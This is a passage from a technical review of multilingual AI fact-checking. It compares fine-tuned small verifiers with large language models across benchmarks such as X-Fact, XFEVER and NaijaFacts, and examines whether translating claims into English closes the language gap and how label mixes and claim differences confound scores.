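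Two hundred claims per language is very little training data. *X-Fact* (Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) is much larger, with 31,189 claims in 25 languages taken from the websites of professional fact-checkers. It leaves out English because earlier datasets already covered it, so it cannot be used to measure the language gap itself. It does show how much training helps in other languages and whether the benefit extends to languages that were not in the training data.

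Fact-checkers use many rating scales, so Gupta and Srikumar translated the ratings into English and, with advice from the fact-checking organisation Factly, mapped them onto seven labels: true, mostly true, partly true or misleading, mostly false, false, hard to categorise, and other. They dropped 54 websites on which a single label covered more than 80% of the claims. For evidence, they entered each claim into Google and kept the snippets from the top five results. The snippets are often too short to be useful. Among the 100 Hindi claims they examined, the snippets were sufficient for 45% and the full pages for 83%.

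The training set has 19,079 claims in 13 languages. There are three test sets:

- **Familiar:** 3,826 claims from the same outlets and languages as the training set.
- **New outlets:** 2,368 claims in some of the training languages, from other fact-checkers.
- **New languages:** 3,381 claims in 12 languages that are absent from the training set.

*When Scale Meets Diversity* (Shcharbakova, Anikina et al., 2025) compares small and large models on X-Fact. After fine-tuning, XLM-R, an older model with 270 million parameters trained on text in 100 languages, reached a macro-F1 of 57.7 on the familiar claims. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters received either a prompt with seven solved examples or LoRA training, and the best of them reached 16.9.

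The large models' low scores show that they had barely learned the task. Qwen 2.5 7B was the most accurate of the three on the familiar claims, at 39.5%, but a program that always answered "false" would get 38.3%. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SEEK*, later trained one of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B, on X-Fact's search snippets, also with LoRA, and got 40, compared with Shcharbakova and colleagues' 14.3. The table gives macro-F1 on all three test sets. The first row is Gupta and Srikumar's original verifier, built from mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT.

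| Verifier | Familiar | New outlets | New languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, fine-tuned | 41.9 | 15.4 | 16.0 |
| mT5, fine-tuned | 47.6 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | 57.7 | 47.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, LoRA, claim only | 16.9 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA, 2025 study | 14.3 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA, 2026 study | 40 | 26 | 22 |

Shcharbakova and colleagues ran all their large models in 4-bit form, which may partly explain the low score, since 4-bit training did much worse than 8-bit training on the African health claims. Whatever the cause, 16.9 is not a good estimate of what models of this size can do. XLM-R's lead shrinks from 41 points to 12 when it is compared with the best verifier that Kumar and colleagues trained on snippets (Mistral-7B, at 46). Kumar and colleagues reached scores of up to 67 by giving the models full web pages, but those pages can include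 the fact-check itself, with its conclusion.

### Did the small model learn label habits?

XLM-R may have learned which labels tend to go with which outlets and phrasings, without checking any claims. X-Fact makes this easy because all its Georgian claims come from one outlet and all its Tamil claims from another, so the language alone identifies who gave the rating.

Gupta and Srikumar found that their own model relied on such habits. Given only the claim, mBERT scored 38.2 on the familiar test set. It scored 38.9 with the search snippets and 37.5 with random snippets in the same language. It reached 41.9 only with details such as the outlet's name and the date. On new outlets, the claim-only model fell to 16.2, not far above the 10.6 for always answering "false".

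XLM-R is harder to dismiss. Habits specific to an outlet are no help on a new outlet, yet it still scored 47.6 there. Moving to new languages, which mostly means new outlets too, cost it only another 4.4 points. If that result holds, a change of language does little harm to a well-trained verifier beyond the harm from a change of source, which is just what this view predicts. (The comparison is approximate, because the new-outlet set has no "mostly true" or "mostly false" claims.)

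However, no other verifier in the table comes within 20 points of XLM-R on new languages, so the result needs to be replicated. XLM-R may also have learned cues that work across languages, for instance if viral rumours are worded similarly everywhere. Shcharbakova and colleagues mention that verifiers did worse without evidence in preliminary runs, but give no figures.

*FactNet* (2026) provides a partial check on the earlier result. It trained a larger version of XLM-R on different claims in ten widely used languages, so the model cannot have learned X-Fact's label patterns. The model scored between 44 and 48 on X-Fact claims in Arabic, Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Dutch. This supports the earlier result if the model chose among all seven labels, since fewer labels would have made the task easier.

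The same worry applies to other high scores from small models. In *PolyTruth*, Gouliev, Wang and Waters (2025) fine-tuned five small models on 60,486 statements in about 25 languages, and the best, RemBERT, was right 87.1% of the time. Fact-checkers collected the false statements, but an OpenAI model wrote most of the true ones. Many of those read like official denials ("there is no such ban"), and a model could do well in any language by recognising that style.

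The training data also has to be suitable. When Gupta and Srikumar added 12,311 English claims from the American fact-checker PolitiFact to their training set, mBERT's score fell from 41.9 to 38.0 on familiar claims and from 16.0 to 14.3 on new languages. They suspect the English claims were too political to resemble the rest.

### A working system in 28 languages

In *Surprising Efficacy of Fine-Tuned Transformers for Fact-Checking over Larger Language Models*, Setty (2024) reported that small fine-tuned models beat GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral-7B at both finding and judging claims. In *Multilingual Fact-Checking at Scale*, Amatya and Setty (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. They built the system they tested, which the company Factiverse runs, and its training data is confidential.

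The system first uses XLM-R to pick out sentences worth checking. After a search for evidence, a second small model, mmBERT, decides whether each passage supports the claim, refutes it or is mixed. Amatya and Setty tested the first step on English sentences that Google Translate had put into 114 languages. They tested the verdicts on 300 claim-passage pairs in each of 28 languages. The table shows macro-F1.

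| Model | Finding claims, 114 languages | Verdicts, 28 languages | Verdicts, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factiverse | 72.8 | 62.1 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.9 | 64.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.9 | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-8b | 47.4 | 60.2 | 61.6 |

Amatya and Setty conclude that small fine-tuned models still beat large ones. Their averages don't support this, because GPT-5.2 leads on verdicts and Claude Opus 4.6 leads on finding claims. On verdicts, the differences between their model and these two are small enough to be chance. The better argument for their system is its cost, about 1 cent per 1,000 verdicts compared with 70 cents for GPT-5.2.

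The last column gives some reason to doubt that adaptation closes the gap. The fine-tuned model scored 18 points higher in English than on average, while the three prompted models' English scores were close to their averages. The English figures seem to come from a smaller sample, but if they are reliable, fine-tuning helped mainly in English.

On finding claims, by contrast, Amatya and Setty report that GPT-5.2 fell from 85 in English to 42 in Nepali, while their own model stayed between 65 and 85 across languages. But they also report English scores of 62 for GPT-5.2 and 90 for their own model on this task, so the size of either drop is unclear. Some of GPT-5.2's errors were in formatting, since about 7% of its answers were not the plain "yes" or "no" that the prompt required.

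The large models beat the fine-tuned one by wide margins on verdicts in Amharic, Hindi and Akan, which includes Twi. Amatya and Setty expect that more and cleaner labelled claims in low-resource languages would help most. Such claims are hard to find. X-Fact draws on dozens of fact-checking websites but has none in Amharic, Twi or any other African language that Azime and colleagues tested.

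## The view that claims should be translated into English first

Few labelled claims exist in Twi or Amharic, but a system that translates a Twi claim into English can use existing English verifiers, training data and published fact-checks. On this view, developers do not need to wait for better models or new datasets, because a good translator would close most of the language gap now.

### Three places to translate

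The most direct method is to translate each claim and give the verifier only the English version. Some systems use a separate service such as Google Translate, while others have the verifying model translate the claim before judging it. Either way, an English verifier can handle a new language as soon as a translator covers it. Each new claim adds a translation cost, which rises steeply if the evidence needs translating too, because a claim may have 20 words and an article several hundred. For a verifier as cheap as Amatya and Setty's, translation by a large model could easily cost more than checking the claim.

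Developers can instead translate a training set of labelled English claims and evidence into Nepali once, then fine-tune a multilingual model on the result. The model reads Nepali claims directly, so translation errors cannot change a claim before the model checks it. But developers must repeat the work for each language, and translating into Nepali is usually harder than translating out of it.

The third option is to leave the claim in its original language and tell a general model to reason about it in English. This takes only an extra line in the prompt, and the model can refer back to the original wording. However, the model still has to translate the claim, and translation mistakes are easy to miss in a long chain of reasoning.

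### Translated training data

In *XFEVER*, Chang, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2023) used the commercial translator DeepL to translate FEVER claims and their evidence into five languages, with about 178,000 training examples in each. The verifier received each claim with one sentence of evidence, so it did not have to search for evidence.

In the "zero-shot" condition, the verifier was trained only on English claims and then tested on the other languages. (This differs from zero-shot prompting.) In the "translate-train" condition, it was trained on all six languages. The table gives accuracy for RoBERTa-large, an English model, and XLM-R-large, a multilingual one.

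| Verifier | English | Spanish | French | Indonesian | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, zero-shot | 90.1 | 79.2 | 72.2 | 54.3 | 39.0 | 37.5 |
| XLM-R-large, zero-shot | 89.5 | 87.3 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 82.0 | 83.1 |
| XLM-R-large, translate-train | 89.7 | 88.7 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 88.1 | 88.0 |

In Chinese and Japanese, the English model did about as well as a program that always answers "refuted". Switching to a multilingual model removed most of the gap, and translated training data removed most of the rest. In Japanese the gap shrank from 7.5 points to 1.6, without lowering accuracy in English. The average mismatch between the verifier's confidence and its accuracy also fell, from 12.2 points to 6.4.

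The conditions were favourable, since all five languages have plenty of text and DeepL handles them well. The test claims were also translations, so the verifier might have adapted to DeepL's style. Chang and colleagues checked this with 600 professionally translated claims, and average accuracy differed by less than a point. But those claims were still translated from FEVER, and claims originally written in the target language could be harder to check. A system that translates poorly into Twi would also produce poor training data.

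### Translated claims

Shah tested two small models on native Greek and Romanian claims, both as written and in English translation. The table shows accuracy with intact evidence.

| Model | Romanian | Romanian, translated | Greek | Greek, translated | English set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.89% | 50.53% | 24.74% | 64.21% | 80.00% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34.21% | 42.63% | 46.84% | 51.05% | 58.42% |

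Llama's gains are among the largest reported for translation in fact-checking. Qwen, which started higher in both languages, gained only 4 to 8 points. Shah attributes the remaining gap with English partly to context lost in translation, and calls the method a stopgap. However, the English set contains different claims, which may be easier, so the models might not reach 80% even on perfect translations of the Romanian claims.

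These gains are hard to interpret. Most of the claims are false, so a model that answers "refuted" more often scores higher even if it understands no better. Shah also had DeepSeek R1 grade Llama's explanations out of 25. Translation raised the grade from 12.8 to 14.6 for Romanian and from 15.3 to 16.3 for Greek, compared with 19.0 for English. Accuracy in Romanian nearly tripled while the explanations improved only slightly, so part of the gain may come from Llama answering "refuted" more often.

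An earlier experiment gave a much less favourable picture. Singhal, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Translation Bias and Accuracy*, took 600 X-Fact claims from each of five language families. Models judged them without evidence, choosing among five labels from "true" to "false". These are GPT-4o's accuracies:

| Claims | Original language | GPT-4o's own translation | Google Translate |
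|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 30.8% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| Slavic | 33.2% | 32.5% | 26.8% |
| Turkic | 26.5% | 25.0% | 23.5% |
| Indo-Aryan | 25.0% | 30.0% | 26.2% |
| Georgian | 4.7% | 21.8% | 21.2% |

Translation lowered accuracy in three families and raised it in the two that Singhal and colleagues describe as mostly low-resource. In Georgian, translation raised GPT-4o's accuracy only to about the level of guessing, which is 20% because the claims are spread evenly over the five labels. A model that understood no Georgian should also have scored about 20%, but Llama 3.1 405B scored zero. Something besides comprehension must have gone wrong, perhaps in how the models used the labels.

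The "translation bias" in the title is an estimate of how poor the translations are overall. Singhal and colleagues calculated it by scoring the translations with CometKiwi, a model that estimates translation quality, and subtracting the average score from 1. It does not show whether translation pushes verdicts towards "true" or "false". For GPT-4o, it was 0.16 or 0.17 in every language family, although translation hurt fact-checking in some families and helped in others, so it does not predict when translation is worthwhile.

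Zhang, Guo and Vlachos (2024), in *Do We Need Language-Specific Fact-Checking Models?*, tested translation on CHEF, a collection of real Chinese claims with hand-selected evidence. When GPT-4 translated both claim and evidence, an English verifier was right 68.0% of the time. A Chinese verifier working on the original text reached 81.5%, and a multilingual one trained on Chinese claims reached 79.9%.

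Some of that lead could come from the Chinese verifier learning to link certain words to verdicts, since words such as "virus" and "vaccine" appear mostly in CHEF's false claims. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write new claims and evidence that kept most of the words but reversed the correct verdict. On these, the Chinese verifier fell to 57.8% and the translation approach to 43.7%. When a language has a few thousand good labelled claims, training on them seems to work better than translating claims into English.

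### Finding an existing fact-check

Translation can also help to decide whether an existing fact-check covers a post. In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models on 16,000 pairs of posts and fact-checked claims that annotators had marked as relevant or irrelevant. In half the pairs, the post and the claim were in the same language, with 400 such pairs for each of 20 languages. They gave the models every pair both in the original and in Google's English translation.

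The table gives macro-F1 on the single-language pairs, first averaged over the four prompts that the researchers tried in both versions, then for whichever of those prompts worked best.

| Model | Average, original → English | Best prompt, original → English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 → 68.9 | 70.9 → 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7 → 75.6 | 75.9 → 78.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.4 → 70.6 | 73.0 → 74.0 |
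| Qwen 2.5 72B | 73.4 → 76.1 | 81.7 → 82.0 |
| Mistral Large | 77.0 → 78.9 | 82.5 → 81.6 |
| Command R+ | 75.9 → 77.2 | 83.2 → 81.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.4 → 74.5 | 80.7 → 81.1 |

On average, translation helped every model, and it helped the weakest one most. But with a well-chosen prompt, the benefit almost disappeared outside the Llama family, and the two best models did slightly better on the original text. Developers who can test several prompts may therefore need translation less. Vykopal and colleagues found the largest benefits in low-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts.

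Translation also nearly eliminated answers in the wrong language. All answers should have been in English, but when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning about untranslated text, Llama 3.1 70B replied in another language 37% of the time and the 8B version 28% of the time. (These figures follow the paper's detailed counts; its main text swaps the two models.) French and German were the most common problem languages for the 70B model. With English translations, the two models together made this mistake only once. An explanation in French can still reach a correct verdict, but an editor who reads only English cannot check the reasoning.

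### What a translator can lose

Zhang and colleagues give an example of a mistranslation accompanied by a wrong verdict. A Chinese claim states that two primary school students in Guangdong were promoted to official posts, which caused much discussion. The word for the promotion, 提干, is a contraction whose first character means "raise". In the English translation, the students "raised eyebrows" instead of being promoted.

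CHEF's evidence supports the original claim. The English translation no longer mentions a promotion, so evidence about a promotion neither confirms nor contradicts it, and a careful verifier should answer "not enough evidence". ChatGPT answered "refuted". It might have made the same mistake in Chinese, but even a perfect verifier could not have reached the right verdict on the original claim from this translation.

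Translation can also reverse a claim's meaning. Vykopal and colleagues' data includes a claim about China sending the clothes of people who had died of a virus. One machine translation of it contains the words "China is right", while Mistral Large's own version describes China as "indeed evil".

In *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context*, Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated how common such errors are. They had models translate questions from 285 languages into English and used GPT-5.4-mini to judge the results. It rated 65% of GPT-4o-mini's translations as faithful, compared with 40% for Llama 3.1 8B and 27% for Mistral 7B. Many of the faults were in formatting, but 7.5% of GPT-4o-mini's translations, 17% of Llama's and 19% of Mistral's changed an action, negation, condition or quantity, any of which can reverse a verdict. Shah also used GPT-4o-mini to translate, though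 it probably makes fewer mistakes in Greek and Romanian than across the 285 languages.

Even an accurate translation removes the original language, which can indicate what country a claim is about. "Unemployment has halved since 2015" is probably about Poland if somebody says it in Polish, but in English it could be about any country. This may explain some of the losses that Singhal and colleagues found, since their models had no evidence to supply the context. Mazumder and colleagues report a similar case, in which a system that reasoned in English was asked in Portuguese about the main ingredient of chanfana, a Portuguese goat dish. The system placed the dish in Spain and answered "lamb".

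The system corrected this when its last step received the original question as well as the translation. Across 30 combinations of model and test, adding this context clearly improved results in 18 and clearly worsened them in two. Smaller models gained the most. Similarly, a verifier could be given the claim in both languages, which would take very little extra effort.

### When the original language works better

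The best evidence against translating by default comes from questions about local facts. In *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, Kang and Kim (2025) gave four models multiple-choice questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests, first in the original language and then in Google's English translation. The table shows the models' accuracy.

| Model | Chinese → English | Korean → English | Arabic → English |
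|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.7% → 52.8% | 69.6% → 62.1% | 79.9% → 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 71.7% → 61.2% | 78.1% → 67.6% | 83.8% → 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9% → 59.1% | 65.5% → 62.8% | 71.4% → 75.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 60.5% → 54.5% | 63.6% → 60.3% | 61.6% → 66.5% |

The GPT and Gemini models lost 5 to 11 points in every language. Llama and Mistral did better in English only on the Arabic questions. Kang and Kim conclude that models tie facts to the language in which they learned them, so a fact documented mostly in Korean is harder to retrieve with an English question. Translation mistakes could also explain part of the loss. *CulturALL* (2026) found a similar drop of 8 points when it replaced questions about everyday local situations with English translations.

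Translation helped just as clearly in other tests. In *No One Fits All*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.1 exam questions in ten languages. Translating the questions into English raised accuracy from 39.0% to 61.6% in Yoruba and by about 8 percentage points in both Sinhala and Swahili, but changed it by little more than a point in Chinese, Spanish, German and Hindi. The benefit was largest among the worst translations, because these were mostly from the languages in which the model did worst without translation.

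The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Wu and colleagues used translated English exam questions, so translating them back roughly restores the original. Kang and Kim used questions written for speakers of the language and chosen for their factual content. A benchmark of translated English claims will therefore tend to make translation look better than it is, while native claims about local matters will tend to make it look worse.

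Whether translation helps also depends on the subject. *MedFact* (2025) translated medical texts originally written in Chinese into English, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 for spotting errors rose from 62 to 67. Medical facts are much the same everywhere, and English has more text about them than any other language. Both models tested also flagged errors more readily in English, which led to more false alarms from the other model, Doubao-Seed-1.6.

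### Reasoning in English

Telling a model to think in English hurts its performance less than translating the question does. In Kang and Kim's experiment, the instruction lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by less than a point in each language and Gemini's by between 1 and 3 points.

Translating into English first usually helps on exam questions that do not depend on local knowledge. *Language Matters* (2025) steered four models into reasoning in either English or the language of the question. Reasoning in English raised scores by an average of 14 points in Swahili, 7 in Japanese and 3 in Chinese, though in Swahili one model gained 36 points and another lost 1. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found that developers can also train models to reason in English, which partly makes up for weak reasoning in other languages.

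Mistranslation remains a risk. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) describes a Hindi maths problem about a man who writes two letters a week to each of three pen pals. The model QwQ-32B solved it when reasoning in Hindi but got it wrong when reasoning in English, because it took the problem to mean two letters in total. GPT-4o-mini classified 77% of the wrong answers to maths problems in low-resource languages as caused by mistranslation, compared with 30% in high-resource ones. Its classifications matched native speakers' judgements about three-quarters of the time, so these shares are approximate.

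Vykopal and colleagues tried a prompt that told the model to translate both texts before comparing them. Llama 3.1 70B scored 77.9 with this prompt, almost as high as its score with Google's translations and its best prompt. Command R+, which scored highest of all the models on the original text, fell from 83.2 to 65.9. The prompt evidently needs to be tested on each model.

### Choosing whether to translate

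Translation should help most when the verifier is weak in the claim's language and the facts are well documented in English. For example, the claim that hot lemon water cures dengue is easy to translate, and English sources cover the facts well, whatever language the claim is in. Translation should help less with a claim about a Nepali town council's new fee. The evidence is probably in Nepali, the names and offices may have no standard English form, and a strong multilingual model could compare the claim with the evidence directly. Claims that depend on an idiom, a hedge or an exact quotation are also poor candidates for translation, and code-mixed posts pose separate problems.

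Translating claims into English can help only to the extent that a model judges them better in English than in the original language. GPT-5.2 judged the *AfrIFact* health claims almost as well in Amharic as in English, so even a flawless translation could add little there. Translation could help much more in Wolof, where the gap was wider, but translation systems have had little Wolof text to learn from.

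A system can also run both routes and choose between the answers. In Wu and colleagues' test, at least one route was right 88.3% of the time, compared with 81.7% for always translating. Their trained selector was right 82.3% of the time, only slightly better than always translating, and it needed two answers to every question. A fact-checking organisation might get more from the second answer by sending a claim to a human whenever the two verdicts differ.

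## Whether lower scores come from the language or from the claims

In Shah's tests, Llama 3.1 8B was right about 80% of the English claims and 18% of the Romanian ones. But the two sets contain different claims, chosen by different fact-checkers and paired with different evidence. The model may read Romanian badly, or the Romanian claims may be harder, and the scores alone don't show which. This matters to all three views, because a gap caused by the claims would not be a reason to use a better model or a translator.

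### The mix of labels

*EuroVerdict* (Russo, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the claims that Shah used. Two professional fact-checkers per language picked about 200 claims that outlets had rated false, partly false or missing context, so the collection has no true claims. Shah took 190 in each of four languages. The table gives their labels and three sets of scores: those of a program that always answers "refuted", those of a hypothetical verifier that recognises 80% of the refuted claims and 40% of the others in every language, and Llama's actual accuracy.

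| Language | Refuted | Not enough or conflicting evidence | Always "refuted" | Imaginary verifier | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 181 | 9 | 95.3% | 78.1% | 80.0% |
| German | 109 | 81 | 57.4% | 62.9% | 70.5% |
| Greek | 161 | 29 | 84.7% | 73.9% | 24.7% |
| Romanian | 171 | 19 | 90.0% | 76.0% | 17.9% |

The program that always answers "refuted" without reading the claim has a gap of 38 points between English and German. The hypothetical verifier has a gap of 15 points, although it is equally good at checking claims in both languages. Llama's gap is under 10 points, so the label mix could account for all of it. Macro-F1 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If "refuted" is one label and everything else is the other, the program that always answers "refuted" has a macro-F1 of 49 in English and 36 in German.

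The label mix can't explain the Greek and Romanian results, since it lowers the imaginary verifier's score by only 4 points in Greek and 2 in Romanian. Llama must have answered "refuted" far less often in those languages. That could be due to poor reading, or to the prompt and the choice of labels. Russo and colleagues gave the same model only two options, and it answered "false" for 237 of 245 claims in eight languages. Thirty of the 245 claims were Romanian, so it got at least 22 of those right. However, the prompt described the claim as misleading, and the articles still contained the fact-checkers' conclusions, so the model hardly needed to read Romanian to do well.

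Shah's scoring method is also somewhat unclear. Shah describes scoring only the refuted claims, but Llama's 70.5% in German corresponds to 134 of 190 claims, and only 109 German claims are labelled refuted. If Shah counted every "refuted" verdict as correct, the score is just how often a model gives that verdict, and a good verifier should score lower in German.

### Outlets, subjects and dates

The German set probably has so many claims outside "refuted" because German outlets often use ratings such as "missing context". Outlets everywhere differ in how they rate claims. In X-Fact, a Brazilian outlet rated a figure for social security spending "exaggerated", which Gupta and Srikumar converted to "partly true". Another outlet might have called the same figure false. Gupta and Srikumar's verifier did about as badly on new outlets as on new languages.

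The subjects of the claims also differ between languages. Russo and colleagues' English claims come partly from Indian and Philippine outlets, and cover Donald Trump, India's 2024 election and an earthquake in the Philippines. Some of the German claims are about farmers' protests, and some of the French ones are about election fraud in Senegal. Saju and colleagues found that accuracy varied markedly between topics, so scores can differ between two languages with different topics even if the model handles both languages equally well.

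The amount of evidence also differs by language. In the full collection, the average fact-checking article has 567 words in English, 968 in Greek and 1,357 in Romanian. Shah removed the sentences that revealed the verdict, but the evidence given to Llama was probably still about twice as long for a Romanian claim as for an English one. Romanian words also usually take more tokens than English words.

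Dates matter because a model may have seen a claim or its fact-check during training. Shah chose models older than the dataset, which appeared in July 2025, but fact-checkers had published some of the articles in 2023, before Llama 3.1 came out. If the model's training data included more of the English articles than the Romanian ones, the English claims would be easier even with identical evidence in the prompt. Having seen a claim in training could also make it harder, since GPT-4o did better on claims made after its training data ended.

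### What parallel and native claims can each show

Parallel claims remove most of these differences. Chang and colleagues gave verifiers the same FEVER claims in six languages, so each claim's label, subject and age were the same in every language. A lower score in Japanese then has to come from the language or the translation.

Translation can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. If a translator drops a negation, the claim's original label may be wrong for the translated version, and the test then counts a correct verdict as a mistake. Such errors make the gap look larger, especially in languages that translators handle badly. But translated sentences also tend to follow English wording, which could make them easier for a model trained mostly on English.

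Parallel claims also tend to be about topics that English sources cover. A model that judges FEVER claims accurately in Nepali may lack information about a land dispute in Pokhara. Native claims test local knowledge directly, but they reintroduce the differences in labels, outlets, subjects and dates that parallel claims avoid.

Researchers can get some of the benefits of both designs by starting with native material and translating it into English, the reverse of the usual procedure. They can also ask the same question about several countries. Two studies from November 2026 do this with questions instead of claims, so they test models' recall rather than their ability to assess evidence.

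### The same questions about three countries

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) separates the language of a question from the country it is about. Native speakers at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin about population and health statistics, and translated them into English. One question is about the age range of the women interviewed in a 2024 health survey. The team then adapted each question to the United Kingdom and the United States and took the answers from official statistics.

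Eight models answered all 1,500 combinations from memory. The table shows their average accuracy for each country, by the language of the question.

| Country | English | Nigerian Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 17.5% | 15.1% | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| UK | 49.2% | 44.9% | 35.2% | 34.2% | 27.5% |
| US | 50.2% | 44.2% | 35.1% | 33.5% | 26.6% |

A test with native claims would compare British questions in English with Nigerian questions in Yoruba. Scores would be 38 points lower in Yoruba, but the language would not explain the whole gap, because even in English, scores are 29 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about Britain.

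Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters much more than language, because changing the country lowers scores by about 30 points, while switching from English to Yoruba lowers them by 9 on Nigerian facts. That comparison somewhat understates the effect of language, since the models scored only 20 points on Nigerian facts in English. Switching to Yoruba reduced correct answers by 44% for Nigeria, 44% for the UK and 47% for the US, so the proportional effect of language seems to be similar whatever the subject.

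The researchers also asked the questions in the Nigerian languages but requested answers in English. Average accuracy barely changed (the largest gain was 1.9 points, in Yoruba), so writing the answer in Yoruba is evidently not the main difficulty. The same models answered nearly twice as many of these questions correctly in English. All eight gave the correct age range in the survey when asked in English, but only four did in Yoruba. The researchers therefore go too far when they infer that a model lacks any Nigerian fact it gets wrong in Yoruba. The main difficulty could be interpreting the question or retrieving the fact from it.

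The 30-point difference between countries applies to a narrow kind of fact. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from a single survey report. When the team tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in English on all 54 African countries, it correctly answered 96% of questions about culture and 98% about politics, but only 26% about statistics. So a claim about Nigeria's birth rate is hard to check from memory in any language, while one about its president should be easy in English. This may be why *Afri-MCQA*, an earlier test of everyday culture in 15 African languages, found that language was the larger problem.

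The models scored about the same on old statistics as on new ones, with 9.2% on the 2006 census and 8.6% on the 2024 survey. Afolabi and colleagues take this as evidence that the age of a fact does not matter, but only three questions concern the 2006 census results, which is too few to settle the point.

### Exam questions from 86 countries

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) uses over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local school, university and professional exams. GPT-5.5 translated each question into English, giving two versions with the same content, and sorted the questions by the knowledge they require. Some, such as mathematics questions, have the same answer everywhere, while others, such as those on folk customs or regional cooking, depend on knowledge found mainly in local sources. The table shows accuracy on these two kinds of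 question, averaged over the languages.

| Model | Same answer everywhere, original → English | Local knowledge, original → English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% → 75.5% | 75.2% → 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% → 76.0% | 72.5% → 63.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9% → 72.1% | 57.0% → 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.7% → 66.8% | 45.3% → 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% → 53.8% | 29.5% → 35.4% |

Llama 3.1 8B scores 16 points lower on mathematics and science questions in their original language than in translation. The content of the questions cannot explain this gap, because it is the same in both versions and requires no local knowledge. Gemini and GPT-5.5, however, score higher in the original language.

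Gemini, oddly, scores higher on physics in 91 other languages than in English. Some of GPT-5.5's translations are probably faulty, since people did not fully check them and checked only some of the benchmark's other labels. Gemini may also have seen some of the original exams in training. Either problem would make its English scores misleadingly low by comparison and would explain part of the 12-point advantage it shows in the other languages on local knowledge. Subtracting the advantage on questions with the same answer everywhere leaves about 6 points for Gemini, and about 6 for GPT-5.5.

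To find facts that models lack altogether, Romanou and colleagues counted the region-specific questions on which 23 models, taken together, did no better than guessing in either English or the local language. These made up 13.6% of all region-specific questions, but 34% of those about Ghana and 30% of those about Nigeria. In a test without English versions, these failures would have lowered the scores for Twi and Yoruba and looked like poor command of those languages.

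The Ghanaian and Nigerian figures may be too high. On about half of these questions, the models did significantly worse than the 25% expected from guessing, so many of them must have chosen the same wrong option, or the answer key may be wrong. A bad translation from Twi could also make a question unanswerable in English, which would hide a language problem. Many of the 23 models are small, so the strongest ones may be able to supply some of the "missing" facts.

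Switching from English to the original language affected answers to region-specific questions about as much as answers to questions with the same answer everywhere. Of the questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English, it got 57.5% of the region-specific ones wrong in the original language, and 54.2% of the others. Across all the models, these two shares never differed by more than 5.8 points. Guessing inflates both shares, since a model that guesses correctly in English has a three in four chance of guessing wrong the second time. In *NaijaFacts*, the models also lost a similar share of their correct answers about each country when tested in Yoruba.

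Romanou and colleagues warn against using their scores to rank languages, because each language has its own exams, subjects and levels of difficulty. Comparing two versions of the same question avoids that problem, but translation errors can still affect the results.

### When translated training data misleads

Translation can also affect the training of a verifier. *FactNet* compared two ways to prepare one for native claims from X-Fact. One verifier trained on claims in ten widely used languages, with evidence from Wikipedia in each language, and none of these was a language in the test. The other trained on machine translations of the same claims into the test languages. The verifier without translated data reached an average macro-F1 of 46.2, compared with 38.7 for the one trained on translations. (The seven individual scores behind the higher figure average 45.9, and one is for Vietnamese,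 which X-Fact does not cover.)

Translated training data helped in Chang and colleagues' experiment, but the test claims were also translated. A verifier trained on translations may do worse on claims originally written in the language. If so, parallel tests would understate the gap between languages.

*FactNet* is weak evidence for this, because the two experiments also used different translators. Its better verifier also did not learn from native claims in the usual sense, because software generated the claims from Wikidata entries with sentence templates. Only the evidence was text that people had written in each language.

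### How much of the gap survives

*AfrIFact*, by Azime and colleagues, allows a rough estimate of how much the language itself lowers verdict scores, because its health claims are the same in every language while its culture and news claims are specific to each one. GPT-5.2's gap between languages averaged 18 points on the culture and news claims and 6 on the health claims. About a third of the gap remains when the claims are the same, although the languages may simply differ less on health.

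Shah's translated claims provide another estimate of how much the language matters, since translation changes the language but keeps the claims. Translating the Romanian claims into English closed 53% of Llama's gap with the English set, and translating the Greek claims closed 71%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, translation closed a little over a third of the gap in both languages. The rest could come from harder claims or longer articles, and some of the improvement may only be because the models answered "refuted" more often after translation.

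The remaining gap depends heavily on the model. On British and American facts in *NaijaFacts*, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored between 6 points lower and 3 points higher in the four Nigerian languages than in English. Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 scored 28 to 32 points lower in those languages on the same questions, a loss of about two-thirds of the knowledge they showed in English.

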